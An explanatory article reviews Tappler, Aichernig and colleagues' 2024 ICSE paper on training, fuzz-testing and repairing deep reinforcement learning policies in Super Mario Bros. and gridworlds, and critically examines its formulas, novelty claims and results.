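# Learning and Repairing Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data: The Work of Bernhard Aichernig and Coauthors

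## The problem, the authors and the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated vehicle, receives a numerical reward after every action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, is a neural network. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, were both trained this way.

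A policy can earn a high reward on average and still fail in particular situations, and an engineer cannot repair it by correcting a faulty line of code, because its behavior depends on the weights of a neural network. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICSE software engineering conference in Lisbon, describes a way to train, test and repair such policies. The method uses data from fuzz testing, a technique that finds bugs in ordinary software by running it on many automatically generated inputs. The authors tried it on four levels of Super Mario Bros. and on gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent moves from square to square.

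### Training again from nothing

The usual way to build a controller by reinforcement learning is to train an agent and then evaluate the final policy. If the policy does badly, a developer changes the reward function or some hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, fixed before training) and starts the training over. Tappler and colleagues compare this to rewriting a program from scratch every time a test fails. Published figures for the number of training steps usually cover only the last run, and they would multiply these figures by the number of runs. If each run takes 20,000 episodes, or complete attempts at the task, and the fifth run succeeds, the total is 100,000 episodes. Their own episode counts leave out the tuning they did on the first level of Super Mario Bros., where they adjusted the hyperparameters until both of the methods they were comparing learned well.

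The comparison with programming helps explain why repair is desirable, but it is a weaker guide to how repair will go. A programmer who patches one function leaves most of the others unchanged, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all its behaviours. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) warn in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* that changing those weights to fix one behaviour also affects the others, including ones that were correct.

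Repair also differs from safe reinforcement learning, a larger field with similar aims. According to Boetius and Leue (2024), safe reinforcement learning requires the agent to respect safety constraints as well as earn reward, while repair makes an existing agent safe.

### The authors

All four authors worked at Graz University of Technology in Austria when the paper appeared. First author Martin Tappler, Bernhard Aichernig and Andrea Pferscher belonged to the Institute of Software Technology, and Bettina Könighofer to the Institute of Applied Information Processing and Communications. Tappler and Könighofer had already worked together on shielding, in which an extra component blocks an agent's unsafe actions. Their *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) deals with agents that explore a partly unknown environment. The ICSE paper builds more directly on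 *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022), which Aichernig and Könighofer also co-wrote. It reuses that paper's search, fuzzing and most of its test procedure, and adds the training and the repair.

Aichernig specialises in software testing and formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying what a program should do and proving that it does it. *Two Open PhD Positions as Graduate Teaching Assistant* (Aichernig, 2025), a notice on his blog, describes the group he is building at Johannes Kepler University Linz, where he became professor on 1 April 2025 after more than 27 years in Graz with a break of four years in Macao. In *Learning-based Testing of Robustness and Time*, his keynote at a testing workshop in Dublin, Aichernig (2023) treated machine learning as a tool for testing conventional systems such as Bluetooth devices and automotive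 controllers. His views on the opposite task, testing systems that are themselves the product of learning, appear in joint papers, and those in the ICSE paper belong to all four authors.

### States, policies and Q-values

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S with an initial state s₀, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives the reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). Tappler and colleagues add a set of goal states and a set of unsafe states, both of which end an episode. The agent completes the task by reaching a goal state and violates safety by entering an unsafe state, for instance by losing a life or stepping into lava.

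A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its quality depends on the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards discounted:

return = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The authors set it to 0.95, so a reward ten steps away counts about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. The agent aims to learn the policy with the highest expected return.

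This objective accounts for safety only through penalties in the reward, which partly explains why trained policies can be unsafe. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point but carries a 1 per cent risk of a fall that loses 25 points, including lost later rewards. The expected loss is 0.25 points, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut and falls once in a hundred times. Even when the risk is not worth taking, a rare failure barely lowers the average reward, so training does little to remove it.

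The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy these values, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step. An agent that knows Q* only needs to take the action with the highest value in each state.

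### Double deep Q-learning

In a small maze, a program can store the Q-values in a table. In the Super Mario Bros. experiments, a state is a stack of four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, and there are too many possible states for a table. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. Training starts from poor estimates and repeatedly adjusts them to satisfy the Bellman equation more closely.

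Plain deep Q-learning has a known weakness. It takes the maximum over noisy estimates, which favours whichever action the network happens to overrate. Double deep Q-learning, which Tappler and colleagues abbreviate to DDQ and use as their baseline, divides the work between two networks. The online network, with parameters θ, picks the best next action a_max. The target network, an older copy with parameters θ⁻, supplies the value of that action. Together they give the learning target

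y = r + γ Q(s′, a_max; θ⁻)

The paper prints this expression as the error itself. It is the value towards which the estimate should move; the standard loss is the squared difference between that value and the current estimate:

J = (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

In an example update with invented numbers, Mario jumps at the edge of a pit and receives a reward of 1. The online network's estimate for that jump was 5.65. In the next state, its estimates are 6 for running and 8 for jumping, so DDQ selects jumping. The target network's estimates are 9 for running and 7 for jumping. DDQ uses the 7 because it belongs to the selected action, and the target is 1 + 0.95 × 7 = 7.65. The error is 2, and the loss is its square, 4. If the estimates were stored in a table, a step size of 0.1 would raise the estimate to 5.85. With a network, the optimiser instead shifts all the weights slightly to move the output in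 the same direction. Plain deep Q-learning would have used the target network's maximum, 9, giving a target of 9.55. If Mario had fallen into the pit, the episode would have ended and the target would have been only the negative reward.

Replay buffers and n-step returns also recur in the experiments. A replay buffer stores the agent's past steps, and each update draws a random batch from it. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so random batches give the network more varied data than the latest few steps would. The agent can also use each step several times. The buffer in the paper holds 20,000 steps, and each batch contains 32. The authors train on n-step returns, which add up the discounted rewards of the next n steps, here ten. A fall then counts directly against the actions that led up to it, whereas one-step updates would carry the loss back one step at a time.

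### Fuzz testing

To test a program that opens image files, for example, a fuzzer starts from a valid file, called the seed, and produces thousands of variants by changing or deleting bytes or splicing two files together. It runs the program on each variant and records the crashes. Many fuzzers also keep the variants that reach parts of the code no earlier input had reached, and derive new variants from them. The aim is to expose corner cases that the programmers did not handle. Testers have used fuzzing on operating system kernels, communication protocols and parsers, and Tappler and colleagues take this as a sign that fuzzing will scale to large environments.

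In their method, the input is a sequence of actions, such as runs and jumps, which the environment executes. The fuzzing does not use a trained policy. The fuzzer searches for action sequences that complete the task, earn a high reward and pass through states that earlier sequences missed, whereas a conventional fuzzer searches for inputs that make a program fail.

### The three steps: train, test, repair

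Training begins with a search that finds one successful run, the reference demonstration. Fuzzing turns it into many different successful runs, called fuzz demonstrations. The agent learns from these and from its own experience, using the algorithm Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD). The authors then test the trained agent from boundary states, which are the points on the reference demonstration to which the search had to backtrack after its first attempts failed. They check whether the agent enters an unsafe state within a set number of steps. If it does, they repair it by collecting the steps of fuzz demonstrations near the failure and retraining the existing network on them. They then rerun the tests and repair the agent again if any still fail.

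Every demonstration from which the agent learns is thus a run that reached the goal. The agent experiences failure only during its own exploration, when it receives a negative reward. The failed branches of the search show where the environment is dangerous, and the failed tests show where a particular policy goes wrong. The authors use both to decide where to test and repair.

### Who repaired policies first

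Tappler and colleagues incorrectly describe the novelty of their work in two places. They state that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to discuss policy repair for deep reinforcement learning agents, and elsewhere in the paper they write that nobody has yet investigated policy repair for reinforcement learning at all.

The broader claim fails because of a paper that three of the four authors had cited two years earlier. In *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning*, Shashank Pathak, Luca Pulina and Tacchella (2017) proposed an automated method that computes bounds on the risk a learned policy poses and then alters the policy until it complies with a stated bound. The method relies on probabilistic model checking, in which a program analyses an explicit model of states and transition probabilities. Nobody can write down such a model for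 a game that the agent sees as pixels, so the paper is a precedent for reinforcement learning but hardly one for deep networks. In 2022 Tappler and colleagues listed it among work on verification and remarked that all such approaches had trouble with large networks, but the ICSE paper does not cite it.

The narrower statement conflicts with *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* by Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, a paper from the 2021 machine learning conference NeurIPS that the ICSE paper does not cite either. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta start from a finished neural network policy, trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm. They search for starting conditions and other uncertain parameters under which the policy breaks a safety rule. One such rule, for a simulated lunar lander, forbids a strong tilt close to the ground. For each failure, they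 find the first state in which the policy's action breaks the rule and train a helper policy to act correctly from the states just before it. Small gradient updates then pull the original policy towards the helper near the failures, so that it changes little elsewhere. The search and the retraining may alternate several times. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta call this "refinement", but it is also repair, because it finds the failures of a trained deep policy and retrains the policy locally.

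Lu and colleagues sort repair methods for neural network controllers into three groups, each of which contains work from before 2024. Some methods continue the reinforcement learning with a reward computed from a formal specification; Lu and colleagues cite examples from 2020 and 2022. Others train the network to imitate demonstrations of safe behaviour. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues pair the learned policy with a safety controller that predicts unsafe states and takes over when necessary. They then train the network to imitate that controller with as little change as possible. The third group, shielding, leaves the network unchanged and overrides its output at run time.

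The ICSE method is closest to the imitation group because demonstrations of safe behaviour guide the retraining, although the agent also continues to learn from reward. Its novelty is narrower than claimed and easier to defend. To obtain examples of correct behaviour, Zhou and colleagues need a controller built on a model of the system, and Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta must train a new policy to learn which action would have been right. Tappler and colleagues use an automated search that only has to run the environment and check the outcome of each attempt. They also use the same examples for the agent's initial training.

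## Producing demonstrations by search and training on them

Tappler and colleagues find the reference demonstration with depth-first search, a standard algorithm that follows one path as far as it can and, when the path fails, returns to the most recent choice and tries another option.

### The search for a reference demonstration

The search starts in the initial state, takes the first available action, and observes the resulting state. If that state is new and safe, the search continues from there. If it is unsafe or already visited, the search backtracks to the previous state and tries the next action. Once every action in a state has failed, the search marks that state as explored and goes back one step further. It ends when it reaches a goal state. The steps that led there, without the abandoned branches, make up the reference demonstration, which is not necessarily an efficient solution.

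Tappler and colleagues gave a small example in 2022, with two actions, a and b, and states numbered from s₀ to s₁₀. From s₁, action a leads into a branch of four states, s₂ to s₅, with no way to the goal. The search returns to s₁, tries action b and reaches s₆ and then s₇. From s₇, action a leads into another failing branch, and action b leads to the goal, s₁₀. The reference demonstration therefore runs through s₀, s₁, s₆, s₇ and s₁₀.

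The search only works if the program can return the environment to an earlier state, either by restoring a saved copy or by replaying the actions from the start. Game emulators allow this, unlike most physical machines. The authors also simplify the search, which in Super Mario Bros. uses only two actions, running and jumping to the right. It can also merge similar states, for example by ignoring the elapsed time. Otherwise, returning to the same spot a second later would count as a new state, and the search would not detect the loop.

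An environment may respond to the same action in different ways, so the search repeats each action. An outcome with probability p fails to appear in n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To observe it with confidence c, the search needs this many repetitions:

rep(c, p) = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

Here p is the smallest transition probability in the environment. For c = 0.9 and p = 0.1 the formula gives 21.85, so the search takes every action 22 times in every state. Tappler and colleagues say this ensures that the search observes all possible states with a probability of at least c, but the formula guarantees that probability only for each outcome separately. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, 22 attempts reveal all ten only about 30 per cent of the time. The user also has to know or guess p, although the method otherwise treats the environment as a black box.

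### Boundary states

The 2022 paper formally defines a boundary state in terms of bad states. A state is bad if, under every policy, an agent starting there reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. For example, Mario is in a bad state when he is halfway down a pit. A boundary state is not itself bad, so the agent can still escape, but at least one action available there may lead to a bad state.

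A trial-and-error search cannot check what every policy would do, so the program collects the states on the reference demonstration to which it had to backtrack. In the example, these are s₁ and s₇. Tappler and colleagues treat these states as a subset of the formal boundary states, but their algorithm does not guarantee that they are. The search also backtracks from repeated states, so a harmless dead end in a maze can produce a "boundary state". In Super Mario Bros., a branch may fail only because the search cannot turn left.

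The search also misses real dangers. If it tries the safe action first, it never tests the fatal alternative, so the list depends on the order in which the program tries the actions. The list also omits dangerous places away from the reference demonstration, and Tappler and colleagues mark such squares in their drawing of a gridworld.

### Fuzzing with a genetic algorithm

One demonstration covers only one path through the environment. To get more variety, the authors use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations by varying and recombining the better ones. Each candidate is a fixed list of actions, and the initial population contains only the reference demonstration.

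New candidates come from crossover or mutation. Crossover cuts two parents at the same random position and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. Mutation alters a single parent by inserting, removing, changing or appending a short series of actions. In the 2022 experiments, each mutation operation affected up to 15 actions, and mutation stopped with probability 0.2 after each operation, so a mutated candidate went through five operations on average. Crossover produced only a quarter of the candidates because the authors wanted diversity.

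The program then executes each candidate and computes its fitness, which determines how likely the candidate is to become a parent. Tappler and colleagues add up three terms, each scaled to at most 1:

F(τ) = 2 · coverage(τ) + 1.5 · r_pos(τ) + 1 · (1 − |r_neg(τ)|)

The term r_pos is the positive reward, such as progress through the level, and r_neg is the negative reward, such as lost time. Coverage depends on the states that the candidate visits and no earlier generation had visited:

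coverage(τ) = |Cov(τ) \ Cov_prev| / (largest such number in the current generation)

Cov(τ) is the set of states the candidate visited, and Cov_prev is the set visited by all previous generations. The 2022 paper prints the set difference in the opposite order, which would count the old states a candidate failed to visit and would favour very short runs. The paper's verbal description matches the formula given here.

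Suppose a candidate visits 30 new states when the best of its generation visits 60, earns 80 per cent of the highest positive reward, and has a scaled negative reward of 0.6. Its fitness is 2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.6. A candidate that repeats a known route perfectly scores nothing for coverage and at most 2.5 in total, so the weights favour exploring new states over perfecting a known route.

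For the ICSE experiments, Tappler and colleagues ran 50 generations of 100 candidates, or 5,000 episodes per level of Super Mario Bros. They kept every successful run, whereas in 2022 they had kept only the fittest candidate of each generation. A successful run may still contain pointless jumps or a narrow escape.

### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the training algorithm, DQfD, in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). They intended it for systems such as data centres, which have records from an earlier controller but no accurate simulator. Tappler and colleagues instead use it where they have no such records but can run thousands of attempts in an environment.

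The agent has two replay buffers. One permanently holds the steps of all demonstrations, and the other is the ordinary buffer for the agent's own recent steps. In the pre-training stage, before the agent starts to act, the program updates the network 200,000 times on random batches from the demonstrations. The agent then plays, fills its own buffer and learns from both.

Every update reduces a loss with four parts:

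J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁ J_n(Q) + λ₂ J_E(Q) + λ₃ J_L2(Q)

J_DQ is the one-step loss of double deep Q-learning, and J_n is its counterpart for ten-step returns. J_L2 penalises large network weights, which reduces overfitting to a small set of demonstrations. The large-margin term J_E makes the agent imitate:

J_E(Q) = max [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

The maximum runs over all actions a, and a_E is the action taken in the demonstration. The margin l is zero for that action and positive for every other action, for which Hester and colleagues set it to 0.8. If the demonstrated action is jumping, and the network assigns a value of 6.5 to jumping and 6.0 to running, the term equals (6.0 + 0.8) − 6.5 = 0.3. It falls to zero only when the value of jumping exceeds that of every other action by at least 0.8.

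Pre-training needs this term because the demonstrations leave some actions untried. In states where every demonstration jumps, the network has no data about running, so its estimate for running could be anything. Q-learning takes the maximum over actions, so it may pick up an arbitrary high value and pass it on to earlier states. The margin term keeps the values of untried actions below that of the demonstrated one. When Hester and colleagues removed the term in two Atari games, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

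The ICSE version differs from the original in how it mixes demonstrations with the agent's own experience. Hester and colleagues sample steps with large recent errors more often, so the proportion of demonstrations changes during training, and in the hardest games it rose. Tappler and colleagues fix the proportion at one half, so each batch of 32 contains 16 demonstration steps and 16 of the agent's own throughout training. The large-margin term applies only to the demonstration steps. A fixed share makes the algorithm easy to reuse for repair, but the agent does not rely less on demonstrations as it improves.

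Tappler and colleagues report setting all three λ weights to 1, while Hester and colleagues used 0.00001 for λ₃. If λ₃ weighted the same penalty in both papers, the penalty would be a hundred thousand times stronger in the ICSE paper and would probably outweigh the rest of the loss. The ICSE paper also lists a separate optimiser weight decay of 0.00005, which has a similar effect to the penalty, so λ₃ may not mean the same thing in both papers.

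### Results in Super Mario Bros.

Tappler and colleagues trained agents on the first four levels of the game, with five runs for each method and level. The agents could run and jump to the right. They received rewards for moving forward and penalties for using time and losing a life. The DQfD agents trained for 15,000 episodes after the 5,000 episodes of fuzzing, and the DDQ agents, which had no demonstrations, trained for 20,000. To judge the quality of the fuzz demonstrations, one of the authors played each level successfully 50 times, and a third group of agents learned from those recordings.

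On Levels 1 and 4, which have only a few scattered obstacles, the fuzz demonstrations made little difference. On Levels 2 and 3, DDQ hardly progressed without them, while DQfD learned to play well with them. Level 2 packs pits and obstacles closely together, and Level 3 consists largely of pits. An agent that explores at random rarely makes the exact sequence of jumps needed there, whereas every demonstration contains one. The search results also suggest this difference in difficulty, since the search produced 31 test cases for the short Level 3 and only 16 for Level 4.

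The human demonstrations led to slightly higher rewards on Levels 1, 2 and 4 and clearly faster learning on Level 3, but the agents trained on fuzz demonstrations were more consistent from run to run. With human demonstrations, the worst of the five runs sometimes dropped well below the others, most visibly on Level 2.

These results show that the full method helps on hard levels, but not which part of it is responsible. The authors attribute much of the benefit to the diversity of the demonstrations, but they did not train an agent on the reference demonstration alone. That comparison would have shown what 5,000 episodes of fuzzing add to a search that takes less than three minutes. The authors also computed only one reference demonstration per level, so the five runs do not show how much the outcome depends on which one is used.

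### Results in the gridworlds

Three of the four gridworlds come from Minigrid, a collection of small navigation tasks, and the authors designed the fourth, ThreeRoomsLava. In DistShift1 and LavaCrossingS9N1, the agent has to cross a single room without stepping into lava. ThreeRoomsLava adds doors and more rooms. UnlockPickup has no lava, but the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box. The reward includes a penalty for distance from the goal, so a necessary detour to the key can lower the agent's reward at first.

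DDQ and DQfD both learned DistShift1 and LavaCrossingS9N1, though DDQ did so less reliably. Only DQfD learned ThreeRoomsLava and UnlockPickup. Tappler and colleagues suspect that DDQ would need a different reward function for these two tasks, which DQfD learned without that change. They present fuzzing as a lighter alternative to methods that first infer a task's subgoals.

The paper's figures for training length are inconsistent. The text gives 1,500 episodes for DQfD and 2,000 for DDQ, but the plots run to 20,000. Both figures in the text are probably missing a zero. DQfD's 15,000 training episodes plus the 5,000 fuzzing episodes would then equal DDQ's 20,000, and the totals also match in Super Mario Bros. If the printed figures were right, DQfD would have used 6,500 episodes in total and DDQ only 2,000.

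### Running times

The table gives average times for both sets of experiments. The DQfD totals include search, fuzzing, pre-training (about half an hour everywhere) and training.

| Environment | Fuzzing (minutes) | DQfD total (hours) | DDQ total (hours) | DDQ time ÷ DQfD time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario Level 1 | 93 | 21.2 | 25.2 | 1.2 |
| Mario Level 2 | 93 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 2.4 |
| Mario Level 3 | 50 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
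| Mario Level 4 | 117 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| DistShift1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| LavaCrossingS9N1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| UnlockPickup | 6 | 1.8 | 20.1 | 11.4 |
| ThreeRoomsLava | 20 | 4.6 | 13.4 | 2.9 |

For the gridworlds, Tappler and colleagues report that DQfD is on average 4.45 times faster. This figure is the ratio of the summed times, and it falls to 2.6 without the UnlockPickup task.

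Running time is also a poor measure of learning efficiency, because it depends on how the agent fails. On Level 3 the DDQ agents die early, so their episodes are short and training looks fast. On Level 2 they can get stuck in front of an obstacle, which makes their episodes longer. The same thing probably happened in UnlockPickup, where nothing can kill the agent and an unsuccessful episode lasts until the step limit. The long runs also explain why there are only five of each. According to ICSE's *Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (2024), a conference page about the published code and data, a single Mario experiment takes between 12 hours and 3 days.

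### Whether mediocre demonstrations hold an agent back

The large-margin term rewards the agent for copying the demonstration, even when the demonstrated action was poor. Half of every batch comes from runs that merely reached the goal, so the agent might learn their poor actions too. Researchers had raised this concern before the ICSE paper. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, warned that methods combining imitation and reward can be very sensitive to noisy demonstrations. *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations* (2022) makes a similar criticism of DQfD and related methods, which often struggle to surpass their expert. The original results are mixed on this point. The agents of Hester and colleagues beat their best human demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games.

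Imitating demonstrations can greatly lower an agent's success rate. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning…*, retrained a simulated robot arm after putting a larger obstacle in its way. Without demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 93.8 per cent of its final training episodes. Two methods that add an imitation loss reached 7.3 and 3.5 per cent when they learned from a poor demonstration. That demonstration never reached the goal, however, so it would not have qualified as a fuzz demonstration. The experiment also used ten complete human demonstrations, which are closer to fuzz demonstrations because they all avoided the obstacle and reached the goal. With these, the same two methods reached only 32 and 37 per cent.

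The effect was not universal. When Sun and colleagues replaced the obstacle with a tall box, the imitation method they tested succeeded in 94 per cent of episodes, compared with 25 per cent without demonstrations. Like the ICSE agents, their imitation methods drew half of each batch from demonstrations. But they used soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous movements, and started from a policy that had already learned a similar task, so their results are only indirect evidence about DQfD.

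Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, applied deep Q-learning to UnlockPickup itself. A language model wrote a program that solves the task, and the researchers replaced one or two of its skills, such as finding the key, with random actions. They kept only the successful runs and pre-trained a network on them. These runs resembled fuzz demonstrations, reaching the goal with some aimless steps. The agents started well but collapsed to almost no reward between 500,000 and 1 million steps. When one skill was random, they mostly recovered to a reward between 0.4 and 0.7 by 2 million steps. A variant that learned which states were promising, without copying actions, did not collapse, and in most of the cases with one random skill it reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. Agents without any help stayed near zero.

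Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to new experience overwriting the imitated behaviour before the agent has found a substitute. DQfD is partly protected against this because it never discards the demonstrations and keeps applying the large-margin term. The drawback is that the agent also stays biased towards the demonstrated actions.

Diverse demonstrations may weaken that pull. Suppose half of them jump at a certain spot and half run. The imitation loss is zero for the first group only if the agent values jumping at least 0.8 above running, and for the second only if it values running at least 0.8 above jumping. The two losses add up to 1.6 whenever the values differ by 0.8 or less, so imitation favours neither action and the reward decides between them. This follows from the formula, though nobody has tested whether it happens in the Mario agents. A single demonstrator with a consistent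 bad habit would still pull the agent toward that habit.

There is also some evidence that fuzz demonstrations are better than one might expect of runs produced by fuzzing. In 2022 Tappler and colleagues compared fuzzed runs with ordinary DDQ agents on Level 1. When the agents played almost the whole level themselves, only the best of them, trained for 80,000 episodes with the smallest set of actions, earned more than the fuzzed runs. But those runs were the fittest of each generation, so the larger, less selective collection in the ICSE experiments was probably worse on average.

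Levels 1 and 4, where DDQ can learn without help, provide the most direct test of whether the fuzz demonstrations held agents back. If they had, DQfD should have ended up below DDQ there, as the imitation methods did on the robot arm, but it did not. Fuzz demonstrations were also nearly as useful as human ones, but this comparison is less conclusive because the human player was one of the authors, who may have been mediocre too. On Level 3, where the human recordings had the clearest advantage, Tappler and colleagues expect longer training to close the gap. They do not report how much reward the demonstrations earned, so it is unknown whether the agents surpassed them.

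## Testing a policy for unsafe behaviour and repairing it

The training results measure how much reward an agent earns when it plays from the start. Tappler and colleagues test how it handles dangerous situations by placing it in the boundary states, where the search had to backtrack, and observing whether it survives.

### How a test works

Suppose the reference demonstration reaches a boundary state at the edge of a pit after 120 actions. The test program replays those 120 actions and then lets the trained policy act for a set number of steps. The test fails if Mario enters an unsafe state within those steps and passes otherwise. The environment may respond differently each time, so the program runs every test several times and records how often each one fails.

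The program replays the opening actions to bring the agent to the pit, so it can test the end of a level even with an agent that usually dies near the beginning. The failure rate does not measure the agent's risk of dying in an ordinary game, because the agent might never enter some of these situations by itself. An agent can also pass without making progress, for example by getting stuck against an obstacle or turning on the spot in a gridworld, since neither violates safety.

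In 2022 Tappler and colleagues recommended tests considerably longer than the shortest path to the next unsafe state, and they let the policy act for 40 steps. For the ICSE experiments they made each test short enough to end before the next boundary state, so that it covers a single danger.

The simple test suite has one test per boundary state. The 2022 paper also describes two larger suites. One adds tests that start from states on the reference demonstration a few steps before or after each boundary state. The other goes back k steps from the boundary state and tries every sequence of k actions before the policy takes over. With two actions and k = 2, this gives four tests per boundary state, but the number grows quickly with more actions. When the agent had the largest action set, this suite did not finish on Level 2 in time for the paper's submission. It can also produce tests that no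 policy could pass, because some sequences send Mario over the edge, and he may still be falling when the policy takes over. The authors discard a test only if the replayed actions alone consistently end the episode.

The ICSE version adds a 1 per cent chance at every step that the program chooses a random action instead of the policy's. Over 40 steps, the probability of at least one random choice is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. The Mario agents have only two actions, so if both are equally likely, a random choice matches the policy's half the time. The probability that at least one action changes is then about 18 per cent.

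Tappler and colleagues give two reasons for the disturbance. It leads the agent into states that the policy alone would not visit, including dangerous places away from the reference demonstration. It also shows how close a policy comes to violating safety. An agent that walks beside lava may never step into it by choice, but one wrong action can kill it, whereas an agent that keeps its distance has time to recover. A test can therefore fail even when every action the policy chose was reasonable.

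### The 2022 safety results

Tappler and colleagues first used these tests, without the random actions, on three DDQ agents that had trained on Level 1 for 80,000 episodes, each with a different set of available actions. The safest agent, which could only run and jump to the right, failed 10 per cent of the simple suite's tests. The least safe had the largest action set and failed about 38 per cent. Most of its failures came later in the level, because agents explore the early part most during training. Tests that started a few steps away from the boundary states exposed faults at two places where the simple suite had found none.

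On Level 2, which has more boundary states, the agents did considerably worse. Even the safest failed almost every time at several of them.

Each test ran ten times, which is too few to detect rare faults reliably. If an agent fails in a given state one time in ten, the probability that ten runs all miss the fault is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. In one experiment, the simple suite found failures at a boundary state, but a larger suite that included the same test found none there.

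The authors also compared safety with reward. Across all agents, four stages of training and all test suites, the correlation between mean reward and failure rate was −0.7. Agents that earned more reward usually failed less, but about half of the variation in failure rates remains unexplained. Part of the correlation arises because they measured reward during the test runs themselves. Losing a life deducts 25 points and ends the episode, so failures automatically lower the reward.

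Among the agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest received the lowest reward. It could also walk slowly and turn left, so it may have stayed alive partly by making little progress. After 80,000 episodes, the safest agent also received the highest reward.

Because reward and safety can diverge, Tappler and colleagues tested whether giving the penalty for dying more weight would make agents safer. They rewarded agents only for finishing a segment of the level, defeating enemies or collecting power-ups. The penalty stayed at 25 points, so it was larger relative to the total reward. After 20,000 episodes, these agents were less safe than those with the normal reward in every comparison but one. The researchers suspect that the rarer rewards made the task harder to learn.

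### The repair algorithm

Testing yields a list of repair states, where the policy behaved unsafely. The repair algorithm also receives the policy's network, the fuzz demonstrations, a distance function d and a maximum distance Δ. It goes through every step of every demonstration and keeps those that lie close to a fault:

repair experiences = all steps (s, a, r) with d(s, s_R) ≤ Δ for at least one repair state s_R

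For Super Mario Bros., the distance is the difference between two horizontal positions in the game's coordinates. Tappler and colleagues set Δ to the length of a test times the average distance Mario travels per step. If a test lasts 40 steps and Mario moves an average of 3 units per step, Δ is 120. For a repair state at position 1,000, the algorithm keeps all demonstration steps between 880 and 1,120, which cover the approach to the danger and the escape from it. This distance ignores height, so a step on a high platform counts as close to a fault on the ground below. If the demonstrations contain too few steps near a fault, the user can run another search there.

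The authors state that their method does not need exact state information, only the reward of a run and whether the run violated safety. The agent does learn from images alone, but the Mario repair reads Mario's coordinates from the game, which fits poorly with that statement. The authors mention an alternative that would avoid using coordinates, which is to match runs by step number, for example step 120 of one run with step 120 of another. This requires demonstrations of similar length, and they do not report trying it.

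The algorithm then puts the repair experiences into the demonstration buffer. The unrepaired policy fills the agent's own replay buffer, initially empty, by playing, which takes 20,000 steps with the paper's settings. Ordinary DQfD pre-training uses only demonstrations, which would be an abrupt change of data for a network that has already learned to play. The repair version therefore mixes in steps from the policy's current behaviour.

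Pre-training raises the share of repair experiences gradually. At update i out of N, the share is

share(i) = i × target share / N

and the number of repair experiences in the batch is the batch size times this share, rounded up. The authors use batches of 32, a target share of one half and 200,000 updates. After 50,000 updates, a batch contains 4 repair experiences and 28 of the policy's own steps. Halfway through it contains 8 repair experiences, and at the end 16.

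The agent then plays another 5,000 episodes, and the network continues to learn from equal numbers of repair experiences and new steps. To change the policy carefully, Aichernig and his coauthors reduce the weight of the large-margin imitation term from 1 to 0.1. They also make random exploration fade about ten times faster, reasoning that a policy under repair already performs well.

These measures limit the change to the policy only indirectly. The loss applies a large-margin term to the repair experiences but not to the policy's own steps, so it does not penalise the network for choosing a different action where the old one was safe. New steps also replace the old policy's steps in the buffer.

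After training, the authors run the tests again. If any fail, they start another round and add the new repair states to the old ones, so that the data for the earlier faults stay in the training set. They found that one or two rounds were usually enough.

### Repair compared with extended training

Tappler and colleagues compared repair with extended training to check whether the agents simply needed more training. They ran each procedure five times, starting from the same DDQ policy, which had trained for 15,000 episodes. Extended training added another 15,000 episodes. Repair added 10,000 over two rounds, which, with the 5,000 already used for fuzzing, gave the same total of 30,000.

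Repair and extended training have the same budget of episodes, but every repair round also includes at least 200,000 pre-training updates, which extended training lacks. The episode total also leaves out the episodes that the unrepaired policy plays to fill its buffer.

**Level 3.** DDQ had not found a good policy for this level, and extended training improved neither its reward nor its safety. The first round of repair brought test failures close to zero, but the reward stayed low because the agent kept dying at a point that no test covered. Every test begins by replaying the reference demonstration, so a policy can pass the tests beyond such a point even if it never gets there in an ordinary game.

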